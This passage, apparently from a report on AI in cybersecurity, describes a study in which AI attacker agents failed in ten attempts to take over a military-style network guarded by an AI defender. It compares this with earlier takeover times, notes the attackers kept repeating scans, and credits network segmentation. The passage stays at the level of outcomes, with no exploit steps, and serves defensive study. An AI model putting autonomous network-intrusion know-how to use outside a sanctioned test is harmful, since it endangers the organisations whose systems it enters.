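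The attackers failed to take over the military network in all ten attempts, but the AI defender may not have been the reason. In the earlier experiments, an agent needed about 48 hours to take over a military-style network that nobody was defending, compared with four hours for a company network. The attackers in the June study had only about five and a half hours. The researchers think more time would have changed nothing, because the agents had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating their scans. The network's design may still have mattered more than the defender, which would support the older advice to divide a network into sections so that an intruder who gets into one cannot easily reach the rest.
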